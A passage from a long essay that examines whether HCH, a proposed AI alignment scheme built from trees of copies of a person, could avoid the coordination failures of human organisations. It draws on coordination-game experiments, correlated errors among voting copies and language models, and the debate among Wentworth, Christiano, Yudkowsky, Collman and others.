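Nobody gains by letting the others down. A player who expects everyone else to choose 7 should choose 7 too. Large groups still fail very reliably. Weber collected the results of several experiments in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006). The table gives the lowest number chosen in the fifth round.

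| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

This looks like strong evidence for Wentworth. People who agree about the best outcome, and can't gain at each other's expense, still end up with the worst of the outcomes they could settle on. They don't know what the others will do, and one cautious person in a large group is enough to make the result worse for everyone.

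However, the players agree only about the best outcome. When things go wrong, each loses their own money, and this strongly affects what they choose. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes what happened when the researchers made high numbers free by removing the last term of the formula. In the first round, 84% of the players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the researchers restored the cost, 84% of the same players were choosing 1 within five rounds.

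We can also calculate how much a shared aim should help. Suppose that each of the other 14 players in a group of 15 chooses either 7 or 1. A player who cares only about their own earnings loses $0.60 by choosing 7 instead of 1 if anyone else chooses 1, and gains $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7. They should choose 7 only if the chance that everyone else will is above 50%, which requires each of the others to choose 7 with a probability of over 95%. A player who cares about the whole group's earnings risks the same $0.60 but could gain $17.40, so they should choose 7 if that chance is above 1 in 30, which requires a probability of only about 78% for each of the others.

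Copies of H would do even better than this, because each could expect the others to choose as he does, and H could resolve in advance always to choose 7. Students who have never met have neither advantage. The game supports Wentworth's general claim that groups can fail even when their members' interests don't conflict, but HCH should avoid this particular failure.

Real firms avoid it quite often, and Weber wanted to know how. He started with two students playing and added others a few at a time, on a schedule everyone knew, until all 12 were playing. In some sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round, while in others they had waited in a different room and knew nothing about those rounds. Weber compared these groups with groups of 12 that had played together from the start.

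No group that started at full size or had uninformed newcomers kept its lowest number above 1. Several groups with informed newcomers did, and some of those reached 7. So a group can grow large without losing a good habit, provided that new members know about it and everyone knows that they do.

HCH has no gradual growth of this kind. Every node is a newcomer who hasn't seen what the other copies did in earlier rounds. But a copy of H already knows H's habits, and in strong HCH the copies could leave each other a written history. Weber also notes that large groups find the game difficult even when the players can talk, so letting the copies exchange messages may not be enough.

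In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) tested a version of the game in which large groups were more profitable, players could leave their groups, and groups could merge. Efficient large groups came to dominate in most of the communities. The failures in Weber's table are thus partly a result of putting strangers into fixed groups. Start-ups are more like these voluntary groups, because their members chose to join and can leave.

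### How similar are these groups to HCH?

The table compares these groups with HCH on the four conditions that are supposed to make it work better than a firm.

| Group | Shared aim | Identical members | Free labour | Procedure prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups of about 20 people | Mostly | No | No | Probably little |
| Group house | Partly | No | No | Only after the charge |
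| Lightcone | Mostly | No | No | A habit of naming prices |
| Engineering teams | Probably | No | No | Unknown |
| Students with ropes or shouting | Hardly | No | No | A signal to start |
| Students choosing numbers | Only about the best outcome | No | No | No |
| HCH | Yes, apart from selfish wishes | Yes | Yes, in theory | Yes, if H prepares one |

At best, the small organisations resemble HCH in having a shared aim. But Dai's question was also about unlimited free labour, and a start-up with 20 people is far from having that. Its founders may know that somebody should check every specification with the customer, but have nobody to do it.

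Wentworth argued that anyone who expects HCH to escape the usual problems needs a reason to believe that its differences from real institutions address the main things holding those institutions back. That is a reasonable starting point, but the examples supply some such reasons. A procedure prepared in advance would have spared the group house its weekly negotiations, and identical players would all have chosen 7. Identical colleagues and free labour would not have solved the engineer's problem, however, because neither would have given anyone more time to understand the lasers. The strength of Wentworth's inference from start-ups to HCH therefore depends on how large a share of the start-ups' problems resembled the engineer's, and nobody in the discussion estimated that share.

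The discussion also relied on people's memories of their own workplaces. Wentworth judged that his colleagues weren't manipulating who got credit, but research on overclaiming suggests that people often distort credit without noticing. This may have happened at the start-ups more than he saw, and if so, some of their problems had the cause Dai suspected. The opposing testimony has similar weaknesses. Companies that reached a valuation of $100 million are the successes, so we can learn little from them about how many others hired 100 people and collapsed. People who enjoy working in teams may also remember the good teams best.

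One commenter said that both sides could play an "endless and uninteresting game" of finding examples for and against splitting up problems. Wentworth answered that the real world offers far more evidence than experiments do, and that this evidence is far easier to gather. He added that HCH needs most real problems to be divisible, so a steady supply of problems that people divide badly would be enough to rule it out. But there are so many companies that anyone could collect a steady supply of bad examples even if they made up only 1% of cases.

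A fairer test would compare start-ups of the same size, some with a lot of credit bending and some with very little, and count how often each kind missed a deadline or built the wrong thing. If those with little credit bending failed almost as often, Wentworth would have good evidence that self-interest matters less than economists assume. The laboratory experiments can't replace this comparison because their tasks are pulling, shouting and choosing a number. None requires anyone to decide how to divide a problem, which Ought later tested.

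## Which problems can unlimited labour solve?

A second person with an hour to spend would not have helped the engineer whose colleagues needed much longer than that to understand the project. Many other jobs do get easier with more people. If a proof might start in any of 500 ways, 500 copies of H can try one each, and it doesn't matter if 499 of them fail. Copies can also check each other's work, or do the same job several times in case one of them makes a mistake. In HCH, an extra copy is worth using whenever it adds something that the others didn't.

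### A vote among copies

Suppose 101 copies of H answer a yes-or-no question and the top node accepts the majority's answer. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the accuracy of such a vote approaches 100% as voters join, if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent.

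Now suppose that 30% of questions mislead every copy into a wrong answer, and that each copy is right about 86% of the time on the rest. Each copy is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is almost always right on the questions that don't mislead the copies, but its overall accuracy can't exceed 70%, however many copies vote. Voting can also make things worse. If each copy has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of 101 independent copies has only a 2% chance.

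*Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes a group of n voters is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the voters' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

| Correlation | 11 copies | 101 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 101 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
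| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Researchers have measured this correlation for language models, though nobody can measure it for copies of a person. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. When the same model answered a question twice, the errors had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the data set. By the formula, an unlimited number of answers from one model would be worth only 1.1 to 1.4 independent ones. The rest of the variation was almost completely independent, so averaging removes a model's random errors but not the mistakes it makes every time.

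Answers from different models had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60. This somewhat supports the suggestion that H should be several different people, although at those correlations even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.7 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the best people might differ less than the designers hoped.

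Variety can matter more than individual skill. In experiments with programs that play the board game Go, teams of four to six different programs that voted on each move did better than a team of copies of the strongest one. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* explains this with a model in which each program chooses its moves partly at random. If a program picks a bad move 40% of the time and the best move only 35%, adding copies makes the bad move more likely to win the vote.

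### Correcting occasional failures

Christiano saw early that a tree could multiply mistakes, for the same reason that a product made of 100 parts often fails. In his remedy, reliability amplification, three agents discuss what to do and each proposes an action. They vote for every proposal they approve of, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of the three agents fails independently 1% of the time, two or more fail only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one fails about 2.9% of the time, and then the outcome depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal. If they can't, the scheme picks one of the three proposals at random and fails 1% of the time overall, the same as a single agent.

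Ordinary computers correct errors by doing a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because all the correct calculations give the same number. In Christiano's setting, there may be 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree on one, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. Long plans are even harder, because once the group has adopted one agent's plan, the others may not understand it well enough to take over if that agent fails.

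A commenter asked whether reliability amplification relied on independent results, since three identical agents would have nothing to add to each other. Christiano was assuming that agents fail rarely and by chance. He treated questions that reliably make an agent fail as a separate problem, security amplification. Reliability amplification could therefore help when 101 copies are each right 60% of the time by luck, but not with the 30% of questions that mislead them all.

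### Where to divide a problem

Wentworth's objections concern things he thinks extra copies can't supply, such as good interfaces. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* he describes a designer who asked an engineer to keep a web page as it was but "put this part at the top". The engineer said this would push everything else down, and the designer insisted it wouldn't. They argued for about 30 minutes. Each was right about their own software, because the designer's built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down.

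The designer and the engineer wanted the same thing from the page, so this is a real coordination failure without conflicting interests. But it is a poor guide to HCH, because two copies of H would have learned to use the same software and would mean the same thing by "top". One commenter expected communication among copies to be smooth for this reason. Copies may still become different during their hour of work, but they start with much more in common than a designer and an engineer do.

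Wentworth also has in mind a difficulty that identical copies wouldn't fix. He thinks people struggle to find good ways of dividing problems that nobody has divided well before. He borrows an example from the designer Don Norman, whose fridge had two controls, seemingly one for the freezer and one for the fresh food. The fridge had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each affected both temperatures.

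Suppose H's freezer is at −16°C and his fresh food is at −4°C, but he wants −18°C and 4°C. He asks one copy to correct the freezer with the thermostat and another to correct the fresh food with the other control. Each calculates the right setting assuming the other control won't move. If the room is at 20°C and each compartment cools in proportion to the cold air it receives, the freezer ends up at about −26°C, even though both copies calculated correctly.

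A single copy with both controls would have got both temperatures right in the first round. The two copies can also get within a quarter of a degree of both targets after eight rounds, if they keep reading the thermometers and adjusting. HCH has more than enough labour for the extra rounds, so dividing the task badly only makes the work less efficient here. But without thermometers, both copies would report success after the first round, and the node above would have no reason to doubt them.

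### What coordinators earn

Wentworth's evidence that coordination is scarce comes mostly from pay. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* he notes that entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers spend much of their time getting other people to work together, and that these jobs are all associated with very high pay. Within each job, those who coordinate more people tend to earn more. He concludes that coordination is one of the tightest limits on what the economy can produce.

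He also gives examples in which nobody had bad intentions. The marketing staff of a car dealership advertise particular cars, but the sales staff don't know which ones, so they are confused when customers call about them. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios. An army officer who needed to speak to the marines had to walk to a pay phone and call through a base in North Carolina.

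A reviewer of the essay suggested other reasons for the high pay. Coordination may be risky and unpleasant work, or it may require things that few people have, such as land, money, legal privileges or other people's trust. A developer who owns the only empty site near a railway station can become rich without being unusually good at coordinating builders. HCH does not need the site, so coordination would probably be less scarce in HCH than the high pay suggests.

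Wentworth himself gave some weight to how expensive particularly good coordinators are. A firm may be able to afford only one, but if H is a good coordinator, so is every node in HCH, at no extra cost.

Free labour could also bring together facts that nobody has thought to combine. If 1,000 copies each write a page of findings, there are 499,500 pairs of pages. HCH can give each pair to a fresh copy, who checks whether the two pages together suggest something that neither does alone. At the furniture firm, one of these copies would read about both the customers who don't mind waiting and the warehouse's bad Tuesdays. No real firm could pay for half a million readings. But if the copies think 1% of the pairs matter, they will send nearly 5,000 suggestions up the tree, and somebody has to recognise the good ones.

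### Recognising a good answer

Wentworth thinks this kind of recognition sometimes can't be delegated. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* he imagines somebody who knows how to cure cancer within five years for a billion dollars. Jeff Bezos has the money, but he can't distinguish that person from the thousands of others who claim to know. He could hire an adviser to choose for him, but then he would have to choose the adviser. Wentworth told Collman that someone who can't tell real expertise from prestigious fakery probably can't tell who else can, and that hiring advisers to choose advisers has the same problem. He considered this a limit on what HCH can do, not just on its efficiency.

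In HCH, every adviser is a copy of H. If H can't recognise a good cancer researcher, a fresh copy of him can't either, and the copy has only an hour to learn.

A test of 15 language models gives some idea of how much a group can lose in this way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Copies in HCH might do better, because a node can read the reasons for each answer as well as count the votes.

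The main reply to Wentworth is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose one proposed answer in 1,000 is right, and H's check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An answer that passes the check has less than a 1% chance of being right, because so many wrong ones also pass. If five checks make independent mistakes, an answer that passes all five has a 98% chance of being right. But if wrong answers pass because they fool H, they will fool all five copies of him.

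H therefore needs other kinds of check. Someone who knows no medicine can still check whether a doctor's past predictions came true, so H can sometimes recognise an expert without understanding the subject. This breaks Wentworth's chain of advisers wherever experts have a record that outsiders can check. It wouldn't help Bezos much, because nobody has a record of curing cancer within five years.

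Collman thought that for a capable and cautious H, Wentworth's argument mostly showed that HCH would be inefficient. The tree could spend over 99% of its time on making its answers robust, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other. If it still couldn't solve a problem, he saw no strong reason to expect it to give a wrong answer rather than admit that the problem was too hard. He thought the objection was more reasonable when applied to training schemes, which might not be able to be so cautious.

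The admission depends on H noticing that he lacks the expertise. A person who mistakes fakery for expertise usually doesn't notice, so more hours of criticism from copies of them may not help. So Wentworth is right that this problem isn't just inefficiency.

### When the question itself is wrong

The person at the top also has to say what they want. Wentworth argued that if they fail, nobody below them can correct the error, because nobody else knows what they meant. He added that a question written in English is only a stand-in for the real one. He said that staff in software companies often solve the wrong problem even when the boss explains the whole problem in reasonable detail, without dividing it up.

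Collman didn't think the top node should divide a complex question immediately. In strong HCH, it could forward the question unchanged to many teams, giving each a reference back to whoever asked it. Copies could then look up the context, ask about anything ambiguous and compare how different teams had understood the question.

Copies also know a great deal about what H wants. Suppose H asks whether to repair or replace his car, and forgets to say that he drives to work every day. An ordinary adviser wouldn't know this, but each copy remembers the commute and could ask how long the repair would take. The copies lose this advantage if the question comes from an operator who isn't H. They will then agree with each other about what the operator probably meant, and they may all be wrong. They can ask for clarification, but only if they notice that they might have misunderstood.

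Wentworth's example of a lawyer and a business owner raises the same difficulty. The owner knows roughly what they want from a contract but doesn't know the law, so they rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what they want. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better contract than the two could together. People have had centuries and good commercial reasons to solve this problem. A commenter attributed the problem to limited communication between two human brains.

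HCH would distribute the knowledge differently. Suppose the contract involves 30 choices, and the owner needs ten minutes to understand and decide each one. That takes five hours with an expensive lawyer, so in practice the lawyer makes most of the choices alone. If the owner is H, 30 copies can each make one choice, and all of them know what the business needs. But none of them is a lawyer, so they have to learn the law from books within the hour. The choices may also affect each other. For example, the owner might accept a short notice period only in return for a large payment on termination.

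If H is the lawyer instead, every copy knows the law, but there is still only one owner to answer questions. So HCH can increase the supply of whatever kind of knowledge H has. It is most useful when H has the knowledge that is hard to write down and the rest is in books.

### 2¹⁰⁰ people

Shah argued that a hundred rounds of amplification, with two subquestions per node, would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents. That is about 10¹⁹ times the number of people who have ever lived. He thought the approximation would probably be bad, but that so large an organisation could use strategies unavailable to any human bureaucracy.

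Wentworth answered that, as far as anyone can tell, the problems of a bureaucracy get worse as it grows. He granted that this might reverse at some enormous size, but said people could defend almost anything that way, and he wanted a specific reason to take the possibility seriously. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small group at least slightly outperforms one person, a medium group outperforms a small one, and so on. He mentioned size mainly as a reason not to rely too much on our intuitions about what HCH can't do.

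Exhaustive search is a specific reason of the kind Wentworth wanted. Suppose H wants an answer that fits on a page of 1,800 characters, all letters or spaces. A tree with two subquestions per node and 8,559 levels has a bottom node for every possible page. As in the search for the best way to divide 30 items, each higher node sends up the better of the two pages it receives. At an hour per node, the winning page reaches the top in just under a year. Nobody needs a flash of insight or a clever way to divide the problem, and the copies hardly have to coordinate.

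No human bureaucracy could do this, because it requires a number of nodes with more than 2,500 digits. Shah's 2¹⁰⁰ copies could search only texts of up to 21 characters this way, so they would need to be much more selective.

Even the larger tree will return a false answer if that answer seems better to H than the true one. The pages it searches include every false answer that fits on a page, and H can only judge them by how good they seem to him. In the ideal case, then, unlimited labour can replace H's ability to think of an answer but not his ability to recognise it. The search would work well for a short proof that H can check line by line, and badly for advice that he finds hard to judge.

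### A day to learn calculus

In 2018, Yudkowsky challenged Christiano over the short life of each node. He imagined copies of someone who knows only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and stops after that day. He asked how a system of such people could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. A person would need to understand calculus, which no copy lives long enough to learn.

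The copies could leave notes for each other, but a later copy has to read and understand them within a day. They could also follow instructions whose purpose they don't understand. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who speaks no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, a copy who didn't understand the method couldn't tell whether the system was using it for good or harm.

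Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. But he thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each had only a little time. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the choice of H. He accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for a day would ever invent the wheel. If H knows calculus, every copy knows it from the start. The limit then applies to whatever H would need more than a day to learn, which might include the most important parts of a really new subject.

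Wentworth said he was much more optimistic about dividing up problems in mathematics than in anything that touches the real world, and Yudkowsky's challenge suggests a reason. If every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps, the whole proof is valid, even if no single person understands all of it. Copies who check one step each can guarantee that the proof is valid. Good intentions at each step don't guarantee a good result, as the triple-counted YouTube views showed.

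### Ramanujan's equations

Even in mathematics, somebody has to find a theorem before the copies can check its proof. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether HCH could match the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them completely new, and often seemed unable to explain where they came from. Later mathematicians proved nearly all of them. The post accepts that people can check such results by reasoning in explicit steps, but doubts that this kind of reasoning would have produced them.

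In one story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered in order from 1. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem.

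A tree of copies could solve the original puzzle without any insight. The condition on the two totals simplifies to

x² = n(n + 1)/2

so 451 copies can each take one value of n and check whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. Only n = 288 works, which gives x = 204. To find the general solution, somebody has to notice that with a = 2n + 1 and b = 2x the condition becomes

a² − 2b² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. A commenter on the Ramanujan post thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection within 60 seconds.

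The same commenter argued that people exaggerate Ramanujan's flashes of insight. Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. In the best-known story, Ramanujan instantly recognised 1,729 as the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Berndt said Ramanujan had already written this in one of his notebooks.

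That makes Ramanujan's work less mysterious, which helps the case for HCH, because it may be possible to divide a process made of steps. But it also supports Yudkowsky. According to the commenter, mathematicians see such connections quickly after spending hundreds or thousands of hours in one area. No node has that much time, so the designers would have to choose an H who had already spent those hours. They could do this for number theory, but not for a subject that nobody has studied yet.

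Another commenter questioned Christiano's assumption that HCH could match the knowledge gained by any process using only a small multiple of that process's resources. To match an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan, HCH might first have to work out why the AI's methods succeed, and the commenter thought the resources needed for this could grow much faster than the size of the process being matched. That would be a problem for a real training scheme, though not for the ideal version.

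### One problem that nobody can divide

Wentworth accepted that people can divide some problems well, and gave production lines and competitive markets with many interchangeable products as examples. A petrol buyer, for example, only has to state the type and the number of litres, and doesn't need to know how the refinery works. Wentworth objected that aligning AI would require people to divide nearly every subproblem they met, at every level of the tree, and "it only takes one" that they can't divide to ruin the result.

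This is too strong. A subproblem that nobody can divide does no harm if H can solve it alone within an hour. The subproblem may also be unnecessary, if another plan would work without it. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, and H has a 95% chance of completing each. All 20 succeed only 36% of the time. But if there are five independent plans like this and any one would do, HCH can try them all at once, and at least one succeeds 89% of the time.

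Alternative plans don't help if they all contain the same obstacle. For example, every plan might require H to judge which of several theories of intelligence is correct. A subproblem would ruin the scheme only if it were too big for one node, impossible to divide and impossible to avoid. The dispute hasn't settled whether AI alignment contains such a subproblem, though recognising good answers in an unfamiliar field is a plausible candidate. If H noticed the subproblem, HCH could report that it was stuck, as Collman hoped. Otherwise, it would give a confident answer that relied on a mistake.

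## Could the copies design a better organisation for themselves?

Collman's hope that HCH would report when it was stuck came from an exchange with Wentworth in December 2021. Most employees join an organisation that someone else designed, and few can change it much, but copies of H could design their own. Collman therefore thought the faults of existing bureaucracies were weak evidence about HCH.

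His design looked more like science than an office, with many research communities working on the unaltered question and over 99% of the effort spent on catching mistakes. H would be a hand-picked team with carefully chosen tools and plenty of data. If only 1% of the work produces the answer, the tree needs a hundred times as many nodes, but in the ideal version that takes only seven more levels with two subquestions per node.

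Collman thought that extra checking in a real training scheme need only multiply the human training time by a constant. But most of the structures he had in mind for HCH did little work on the question itself, and he doubted that a real scheme would have the resources to set them up.

Wentworth pointed out that governments already have organisations whose purpose is close to HCH's. Intelligence agencies, for instance, exist to help the people at the top make decisions. As far as he knew, they were no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

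### The list that nobody has written

Wentworth's main objection was that HCH will put 99% of its effort into catching mistakes only if H decides it should, and H then has to work out how to make that effort useful. In the car example, H could assign 99 copies to check the sums. They would all confirm that £2,400 is less than £3,000, and none would ask how long the repair takes. Wentworth thought few people can get reliable work out of a giant bureaucracy, even on simple tasks.

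Wentworth also noticed that whenever someone raised a problem with HCH, its defenders answered that H could just do something about it. If that is the answer to every problem, there must be a long list of things H has to do for HCH to work. Wentworth wanted to see the whole list in advance, because people don't reliably think of all the right questions as they go along.

Collman agreed that such a list existed, and said this was the reason for putting a human in the system. If the designers could write down everything H needed to do, they probably wouldn't need H. He was "pretty confident" that his chosen team would find good enough safeguards within a couple of weeks if they could use their own HCH. He would have liked more certainty, but thought nobody could have it about a human. Even with a complete list, the designers would only be guessing that H met its requirements.

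H might begin by asking several independent trees which questions he needs to ask. Wentworth anticipated this suggestion and saw no reason to expect that the resulting list would include every crucial question. Each tree would also have to know how to make such a list, so the copy at its top might ask further trees what he should ask to find out. At some point a copy has to stop asking and write down whatever he can think of.

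Wentworth thought that watching HCH at work wouldn't help either. If H doesn't know that a question needs asking, he can't see that the copies haven't asked it. So if the team couldn't work out the safeguards beforehand, Wentworth didn't expect them to work them out with HCH.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A person thinking alone can also overlook a crucial question and never find out. Wentworth said so, and added that in this case "we simply can't do any better". If his argument showed that HCH was useless, it would also show that thinking was useless.

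Wentworth avoided this conclusion by comparing HCH with a simulated long reflection, a scheme that would simulate people thinking about a problem for a very long time. The simulated people would do as well as the real people would have done anyway, so nobody can reasonably ask for more. HCH instead divides the thinking among copies who each have little time, and Wentworth asked why that wouldn't make them overlook more.

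On this reading, HCH's list of safeguards can be incomplete, as long as it overlooks no more than H would have overlooked after years of thought. Even that may be difficult. Collman thought long reflection was one of the tasks least suited to HCH, unless each copy had much more than a day, because the people doing it would have to change a great deal along the way. But someone who has spent ten years on one approach may no longer notice what it leaves out, while a fresh copy might.

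Wentworth was also too pessimistic about what we can learn by watching HCH. Designers could test it on old problems whose hidden difficulty is now known. For example, they could give the tree the original plans for a bridge that later developed an unexpected fault, choose an H who had never heard of the bridge, and see whether any copy asked about the fault. Success would be some evidence that the tree can find questions its designers didn't give it, although a tree that does well on bridges may do badly in a field nobody understands.

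H can even estimate how many questions are missing without knowing what they are. Suppose two teams of copies work separately, and each lists everything that might affect a decision. The first team lists 40 considerations and the second lists 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it has probably found about half of everything, which suggests a total of 100. The two lists contain 70 different considerations, so about 30 are still missing. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way.)

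This works only if every consideration is about equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 100, but 30 of them would never occur to H. Each team finds 60% of the other 70, which is 42, and about 25 are on both lists. The estimated total is then

42 × 42 / 25.2 = 70

The two lists contain about 59 different considerations, so H would believe that 11 were missing when 41 were. More teams of copies would soon find another 11, and H would conclude that the work was finished.

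Wentworth's argument therefore still applies to the questions that H would never ask. Extra copies can't help with those, but a different person might, so Collman's hand-picked team is a better answer to Wentworth than his 99%. Collman also doubted that the copies would face an opponent who was looking for the questions they overlooked. If mistakes happen by accident, a fixed level of care may be enough. He agreed that a real opponent would make the problem harder, but said HCH would then fail for different reasons than bureaucracies do.

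### Training one person instead of thousands

Shah gave a reason to think HCH could be much better prepared than a firm. A firm that wants its staff to follow an elaborate procedure has to teach it to each of them, so the amount of training grows with the number of staff. If every member of an organisation is the same AI model, the developers only have to teach the model once. The same applies to HCH, because every copy of H remembers what H learned before being copied.

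A firm that gives each of its 10,000 employees 40 hours of training uses 400,000 hours of their time. With the same number of hours, the designers of HCH could train H for 1,000 hours, 25 times as long as each employee, and have 399,000 hours left for writing and testing the procedure. In a tree with a billion nodes, H's training would take almost no time per node.

Wentworth accepted this argument, though not Shah's other reasons for optimism. But he said that if a shared procedure was the main reason HCH would work better than existing institutions, it should be more central to the proposals. He also thought that testing such procedures on people should be a high priority. Some of Ought's work roughly fitted that description, and he knew of nobody else doing it.

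The procedure could include many remedies that individual copies might forget, such as giving each test to a copy who didn't write the answer. But it will not cover every case. In every bureaucracy Wentworth had worked in or around, lower-level staff made many decisions themselves because their bosses couldn't write instructions for every odd situation. He compared these staff to judges, who have to apply laws to cases the legislature never imagined.

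A mistake in the procedure would also affect every copy. A firm's employees might break a bad rule because they are lazy or misread it, and someone may then notice that the work went better. Well-trained copies would all follow the rule. The designers could let a copy break a rule that makes no sense in his case, as long as he records why and sends the record to whoever maintains the rules.

### How much should H decide for himself?

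The researcher William Saunders thought that people often picture HCH in a way that gives them the wrong reasons for trusting it. He described three ways to imagine the person in the tree:

- In the first, Bob is a worker on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He sees one question, thinks briefly, and asks other workers some subquestions. We trust the system because Bob means well and reasons as people normally do.
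- In the second, there is no Bob. Alice leads a team of safety researchers who write down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions for each, and simple computer code that combines the answers. The system only looks things up in their table.
- In the third, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely. Bob studies it and applies it, and the team monitors his work.

Saunders compared Bob in the third picture to a translator. A trained person can translate any ten-word English sentence into German, though nobody could list the translations of all of them. Even at its stated size of 100 million questions, the table would take about 8,300 working years to complete at ten minutes per question.

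Saunders argued that the first picture is incomplete. A tree of well-meaning Bobs might hand control to some unsafe process, on purpose or by accident, and he found it hard to trust the tree to keep working as it grew. He thought that careful design beforehand by people like Alice's team could provide what was missing.

Dai objected that this gives up part of HCH's original appeal. Some people had liked Christiano's approach because the system would learn to reason in ways that humans endorse, so researchers would not have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning before they built it. If Bob only applies Alice's manual, her team still has to find those problems. Saunders partly agreed, but answered that Bob can still correct some mistakes himself, such as a typing error in a question, and that the team could add perhaps 1,000 questions that check whether anything has gone wrong.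 He thought the remaining problem might be easier than designing a safe reasoner from first principles, but still tricky.

Dai and Wentworth raise opposite objections. If the manual covers everything, Alice's team has already done the difficult part, but if it has gaps, HCH depends on what H does when he reaches one. In practice, the designers would have to combine a manual with H's judgment, as a legal system combines laws with judges. They would then need to test how well H handles cases the manual doesn't cover, since they could learn little about that from reading it.

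### Spending nearly everything on supervision

Another commenter took Collman's 99% further, asking what would happen if 90% or 99% of the work went into designing incentives, monitoring the copies and training their reasoning, with much of this tailored to each project. Human organisations lack the money, capable people and time to do this. HCH can copy capable people, and the commenter expected that training could later remove any supervision that proved redundant.

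Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do all this work itself, and that each task seemed at least about as hard as the alignment problem. If the tree's job is to find out how to align AI, it would first have to solve several problems of similar difficulty. He agreed that copying people could change a great deal, but thought HCH was a terrible way to organise the copies.

Wentworth probably overestimated the difficulty for incentives, since copies who want the same result need far fewer of them than employees do. Some monitoring is also fairly easy, because a copy can usually tell whether a message answers his question, even if he couldn't have answered it himself. Wentworth's reply is more convincing about training reasoning, because H would have to recognise better reasoning than his own.

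Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a similar circular problem. It considers a "reflect" command, which turns the whole tree of questions and answers into a record that copies can inspect. This could catch failures that no single copy notices because each one acts sensibly given what he sees. The copy who priced the gearbox could look up the original question, learn that H was deciding whether to keep the car, and report the two-month delay. But each copy can read only a small part of a large tree. To inspect all of it, the copies have to divide up the inspection, and they may do that badly for the same reasons they divided the original problem badly.

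The copies might escape this circle in stages. If they can inspect a tree of 100 nodes well enough to improve their procedure, they may then be able to inspect a tree of 1,000. This works only if each improvement is real and H can recognise it.

The commenter also suggested using two models. The first would imitate H and normally stay unchanged while the second trained, so that people could keep trusting the first. The second would start as a copy of H, then train for particular jobs, such as monitoring, and write reference texts for the first to judge. The eventual aim was to improve the first model as well. The scheme might produce better supervisors than H, but they would no longer be copies of him, so the designers would have to check that their goals still matched his. Dai's case for HCH assumed that this check would be unnecessary.

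### A society instead of a tree

Wentworth thought that copies of himself might try out working in a tree, but that their answer would probably be something like "lol nope". He doubted that a society of Wentworths would have any bureaucracies, because nobody would create one on purpose or work for one that formed by accident.

He expected his copies to form many small teams that worked together in person. They would discuss their work across teams on forums like LessWrong, offer bounties (rewards for whoever solves a problem), and hire each other as independent contractors. Other copies could bet on who would win the bounties. He thought they would do fine. He said that at some point such a scheme is basically a simulation of the alignment research community, or of several copies of it.

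The commenter who had asked him about copies in a laboratory thought strong HCH could support such a society as long as every copy reliably passed on the references that connect its parts, but admitted that we can't rely on this.

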